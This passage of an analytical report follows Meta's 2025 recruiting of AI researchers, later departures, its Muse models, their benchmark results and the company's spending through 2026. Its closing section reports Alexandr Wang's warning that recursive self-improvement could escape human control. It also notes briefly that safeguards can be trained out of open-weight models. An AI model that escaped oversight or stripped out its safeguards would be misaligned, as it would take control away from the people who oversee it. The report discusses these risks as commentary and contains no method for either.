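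| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Technical lead for Gemini's pre-training |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, the running of finished models; earlier spent 11 years at Meta |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI startup | Technical lead for its voice assistant, Maya |

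Seven of the eleven people on the list came from OpenAI, and the three from Zurich, who were not on it, bring the total from OpenAI to ten. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that none of his best people had gone. That no longer seemed true, because several of the seven had helped create the models OpenAI was then selling.

The list also matches what had gone wrong in April, so Zuckerberg seems to have known fairly precisely what he lacked. Llama 4 had no reasoning model, and Bansal, Ren and Zhao had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. The voice features at LlamaCon were not ready, and Bi and Schalkwyk had built voice systems.

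Zuckerberg planned for Meta to go on to Llama 4.1 and 4.2, although executives had recently discussed spending less on Llama. At the same time, the new lab would start research on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

Zuckerberg wrote in the memo that the goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone", but he did not explain what that would be or what people would do with it. He mostly argued that Meta could deliver it because it had more money for computing than smaller labs, products that reach billions of people, and a lead in AI glasses. He also cited a company structure that allowed "vastly greater conviction and boldness", presumably because his shares carry a majority of the votes.

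Isaac and Metz had already reported objections to this from AI researchers. Some said that Zuckerberg had not clearly set out an AI mission beyond improving digital advertising, and others that Meta was the wrong place to build a leading AI company. Isaac and Metz did not name these critics or say how many there were, and any at rival labs would have had their own reasons to criticize Meta. The first complaint still seems fair to me. Advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion in revenue that quarter, or 98%, and listing the company's advantages in a memo does not explain its aims. But the complaint is about how Zuckerberg explained himself. A company that sells advertising can build strong models, as Google had already shown.

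The second complaint had some effect on recruiting. In her August 2025 Verge article, *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Field reported that some researchers had turned down offers from Meta, particularly to join TBD Lab. People in the industry told her that researchers with secure jobs and high salaries were free to choose an employer whose values they shared. Those values ranged from concern about safety to a wish to move faster.

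### OpenAI's response

On 28 June, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, responded to the departures in a message to staff, writing that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". WIRED obtained the message, and Entrepreneur's *'I'll Fight to Keep Every One of You'* and other outlets then quoted it. Chen wrote that he and Altman were talking to everyone who had an offer, and that OpenAI was adjusting its pay and looking for new ways to reward its best people. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports that he would fight to keep each of them, but not if doing so was unfair to the others.

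Bosworth faced the same problem at Meta. A company that matches a huge offer for one researcher has to explain the decision to that researcher's colleagues. Chen's message also supports Bosworth's point about counteroffers, since it confirms that OpenAI was competing on pay as well as complaining about it.

Altman told staff in a separate message that Meta's conduct felt "somewhat distasteful". OpenAI closed for a week around this time to let employees rest, which Gizmodo interpreted as a retreat in the fight over talent.

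Chen gave more detail in December 2025 on a podcast with the journalist Ashlee Vance. According to Fortune (2025), he said that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and set aside $10 billion for talent, and that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and hand-delivered it to researchers he wanted to recruit. Chen was well placed to know whom Meta had approached on his own team, but he had no obvious way of knowing its budget.

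### How many of the recruits stayed

Reports of people leaving MSL began within weeks, but they mixed up different groups of staff. Business Insider counted at least eight departures in the first two months, according to a summary by TipRanks. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure, so their departures are little evidence of whether the expensive recruits were happy. Meta replied that some attrition was normal in an organisation of that size.

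Far fewer people left TBD Lab. A Meta spokesperson, Dave Arnold, told Field that one active member, Ethan Knight, had left, less than a month after joining. Two others whose departures had made news, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had never started work in the lab. Meta may also have come close to losing Zhao, which would have been more serious. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), he threatened to return to OpenAI before Meta named him chief scientist of MSL.

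The better-known departures came a year later. On 14 August 2026 Yu announced that he was leaving to found a company. He wrote that he wanted to pursue something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring. Yu had led work on multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *小扎7亿重金挖来* (2026), reported that Pang had also left.

Tulloch's case shows how misleading the headline sums can be. He joined Meta in October 2025, and reports of his move repeated the disputed figure of $1.5 billion over six years. In September 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he was leaving, having delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant. He had stayed for about eleven months, so if his pay vested evenly over six years, he would have earned less than a sixth of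 the total.

At least one of the eleven researchers in the memo had left by late 2026. At least two others recruited that summer, Knight and Pang, had also left, and the total rises to four if it includes Tulloch, who received a first offer that summer. These are minimum figures because Meta publishes no list and departures can go unreported, but a mass return to OpenAI, which seemed possible in August 2025, would have been hard to miss.

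Meta also kept hiring. By April 2026, it had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Next Web (2026), including Tulloch and Joshua Gross, who had built the startup's main product, Tinker. In August, ten days after Yu's announcement, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had joined MSL. He had previously left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and had returned to OpenAI earlier that year.

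## What Meta built after the report, July 2025 to December 2026

The researchers Meta hired in the summer of 2025 did not build another Llama model. Two people familiar with the discussions had told Isaac and Metz that executives in the AI division were talking about "de-investing" in Llama and embracing closed models from rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This was the only claim in the article that Meta answered on the record. A spokesperson said the company was "fully committed to developing Llama" and planned "multiple additional releases this year alone".

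Meta never released Behemoth, or Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which Zuckerberg had still planned in his memo of 30 June 2025. Its next new model was Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), it was also the first model that Meta released without publishing the weights.

The spokesperson may have believed the statement, since Zuckerberg gave his own staff much the same plan a few days later. The outcome doesn't prove that executives were already discussing a retreat from Llama in June, because Meta could have given up on it afterwards, but it fits the two unnamed people's account much better than Meta's reply. There is less support for their claim that executives discussed using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta began putting its own model into Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its Meta AI chatbot, though it did adopt the two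 companies' practice of keeping model weights private.

### Reorganisation and LeCun's exit

In August 2025, weeks after Meta announced its new AI organisation, MSL, Wang split it into four groups: TBD Lab for the largest models, FAIR for long-term research, a product group under Friedman, and a group for computing infrastructure. In October, Axios reported that Meta had cut about 600 jobs from MSL but spared TBD Lab. The cuts were close to what Wang had recommended in his memo to Zuckerberg that spring, and they partly reversed the expansion that Isaac and Metz had described. Meta cut more jobs in May 2026.

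Wang's group also clashed with longtime Meta executives. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Cox and Bosworth wanted the group to use Facebook and Instagram data to improve the company's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with rival models first. Some AI researchers had complained in June about the same emphasis on advertising.

LeCun disagreed with Meta's whole direction. In his June memo Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence was "coming into sight". Quartz contrasted this with LeCun's view that even "cat-level intelligence" was "very far" away. LeCun wanted to build world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, and he left at the end of 2025 to start a company to do this. He told Heikkilä that large language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and that staying at Meta had become politically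 difficult. He also thought that Wang, who had become his boss, had too little research experience. Meta's later results showed that better language models could make the company competitive again, but they do not settle the disagreement, because LeCun had never called such models useless.

### Muse Spark

In August 2025 one observer told Fortune (2025) that Meta's new team would need "a period of acclimation" before it could develop more competitive models. Muse Spark followed in April 2026. In Meta's own benchmark results, it was competitive with the leading models but did not beat them on every benchmark. Fortune (2026) reserved judgement until independent experts had tested it.

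Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access, and the firm ran its own tests. Muse Spark scored 52 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick scored 18, down from 50 on an easier version of the index a year earlier.

The model was good at interpreting images, and it generated only 58 million tokens during the tests, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Meta reduced token use with a penalty during reinforcement learning. The model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned to compress its reasoning, and then extended it again to improve further.

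Muse Spark's weak point was agentic work, in which a model completes a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office tasks, it scored 1427 and GPT-5.4 scored 1676. If that scale works like LMArena's, graders would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times in five. Meta acknowledged gaps in agentic tasks and coding.

Three updates followed by September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) placed the July version nine points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August the gap was seven points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), and much of the improvement was in agentic work. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that by 2 September only two Anthropic models ranked above a variant of the next version that Meta was previewing with partners. The variant already on general release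 scored one point lower. The testers listed the two variants separately, which helped after the LMArena episode.

Scores from different months are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its index. The original Muse Spark, for example, scored 52 in April but 43 on the version in use by July. How far a model trails the leader on a given date is a better guide.

### Open weights for the older models

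Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters that can run on a single graphics processor. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model's licence, Apache 2.0, Meta's most permissive yet, since it places almost no restrictions on commercial use. But Glimmer was small, and it scored 35 when Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed at the time, scored 57.

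On 15 October Meta published the weights of a far stronger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Running it at home requires two high-end Apple desktops working together. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it for free.

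PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2, from August. Meta had by then released Muse Spark 1.3 and the stronger Muse Wonder, so the model it opened was two steps behind its best. The "US" in Meta's title is an important qualification, because later that month Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, highest among those with published weights.

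Muse Wonder is to stay closed. Wang cited security and performance to explain the company's approach, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The security argument has some force, because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can train a model's safeguards away. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. The company probably also has a commercial motive. It seemed to have handed its best work to a competitor, DeepSeek, and by opening only older models it can avoid repeating this while keeping developers' goodwill.

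### The Muse agent and Muse Wonder

Meta launched the Muse agent, an app, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It was Zuckerberg's first concrete answer to what people would do with "personal superintelligence". Wang said on Cheeky Pint that his agent buys him obscure teas every week from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg has put cameras in his gym, and Muse uses the pictures to coach him in mixed martial arts between rounds. It writes its own software to pick still images from the video. Zuckerberg said he keeps telling it to work faster, because his breaks last only a minute and it once took 30 seconds to reply.

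The agent quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. It passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to figures Witman cites from the research firm Sensor Tower, which is a fast start for an app available in one country. But downloads don't measure regular use, and Meta's other products reach billions of people.

Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, along with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta trained both at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. Developers can build Muse Wonder into their own software for $4 per million input tokens. Only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, can use Wonder Full.

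The first independent result put Wonder Full at 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*).

Two weeks later Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, 60% of which is based on tests with private questions or answers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58 points, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so any Meta model in the ranking was at least eight points behind the leader.

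A model can do well on public tests because its developer has trained it on similar tasks. Meta had addressed this concern when it launched Muse Wonder. It compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Wonder Full on two sets of tasks, one similar to those it had concentrated on in training and one that it had not targeted, and gave the models increasing amounts of time to reason. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted from Wonder Full's score on the familiar ones. Meta attributed this to Wonder Full's larger underlying model. But the comparison covered only Meta's models, so it does not show whether rivals' models do even better on unfamiliar tasks. The October ranking suggests that they may, although the new index also changed the mix of subjects, which could have hurt Meta for other reasons.

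| Model | Tested in 2026 | Weights | Score | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed | 52 | Behind three models |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed | 51 | 9 points behind the leader |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed until October | 54 | 7 points behind the leader |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open | 35 | 22 points behind Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Closed | 61 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol |
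| Muse Wonder Full | October | Closed | 56 | 2 points behind the leader |

According to Artificial Analysis, Google took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November. In early December 2026, Meta was a serious competitor again, but probably no better than fourth among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### What it cost

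The $14.3 billion for Scale was a small part of the bill. Meta's capital expenditure, most of it on data centres and servers, was $72.2 billion in 2025, about five times as much. For 2026 the company expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, the price of the Scale stake covers little more than five weeks:

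14.3 / 34.9 × 13 weeks ≈ 5.3 weeks

Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta had started the year with a minimum spending forecast of $115 billion and raised it in every quarterly report. In April, Meta (2026) attributed its higher forecast mainly to rising component prices, so not all of the increase buys more computing power.

Zuckerberg made this commitment before he knew whether the new lab could build a good model. He told Cheeky Pint that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to write a cheque for "like, $100 billion, $200 billion" although "we haven't seen the models yet". He asked whether Wang was sure it would work. Wang recalls that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii and told him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

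Some investors shared her worry. Meta's shares slid on 29 October 2025 after the company warned that its expenses would grow much faster in 2026, partly because of the pay of its new AI experts, according to Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). On the evening of 21 October 2026, Meta reported that quarterly revenue had grown 26%, to $64.6 billion, and its shares rose by as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) attributed the revenue growth to AI. By the next morning the shares were down 3%, which Moadel's *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (2026) attributed to the company's spending plans.

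Zuckerberg said that the investments were "paying off". The revenue figures cannot show that for the Muse agent, which had been out for only three weeks when the quarter ended, or for Muse Wonder, which had not yet come out. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion. Capital expenditure grew by $15.5 billion over the same period, more than enough to account for the fall.

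To keep paying for AI, Meta planned to take money from its virtual reality business and to create a new class of non-voting shares. The shares would raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

### Wang's warning in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Wang published a post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He was responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software lets a computer check every step of a proof, had certified the proof the day before in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Wang called Claude "an alien mind that we don't understand".

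He argued that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He thought they were still held back by specialised knowledge, the need to run experiments, and "plumbing", presumably the work of connecting models to other systems. Once AI can do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Wang found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over that process if it were "fully unconstrained".

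Wang urged companies to leave what he described as the industry's default path, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). He wanted them to prioritise safety, alignment and security alongside technical progress, and to build technology that gives people more control over their lives. He criticised colleagues in the industry for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is making it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote.

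This is more a change of attitude than a plan. Neither Lichtenberg nor The New Indian Express mentions Wang asking for a law, a limit on training or an outside inspector. His objection to "fully unconstrained" self-improvement doesn't specify which constraints would be enough or who should set them.

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to The Next Web, and it alarmed people on both sides of American politics. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it "madness", with an expletive, and said elected officials should do everything possible to stop the labs from handing control to machines. The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly listed earlier warnings from Anthropic, Elon Musk and a former head of alignment at OpenAI, and asked how many more it would take before people reacted. Both took Wang at his word and wanted others to step in.

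Wang replied that he had meant the opposite of fatalism, that "this path is not inevitable". As evidence that leaders can choose differently, he cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse launch and Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself. Both examples suit Meta. It makes its money by serving billions of people and was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a rule would probably restrict it less than them, though the rule could still be a good one. A delay that Meta chose for itself is also weak evidence that it would accept limits set by anyone else.
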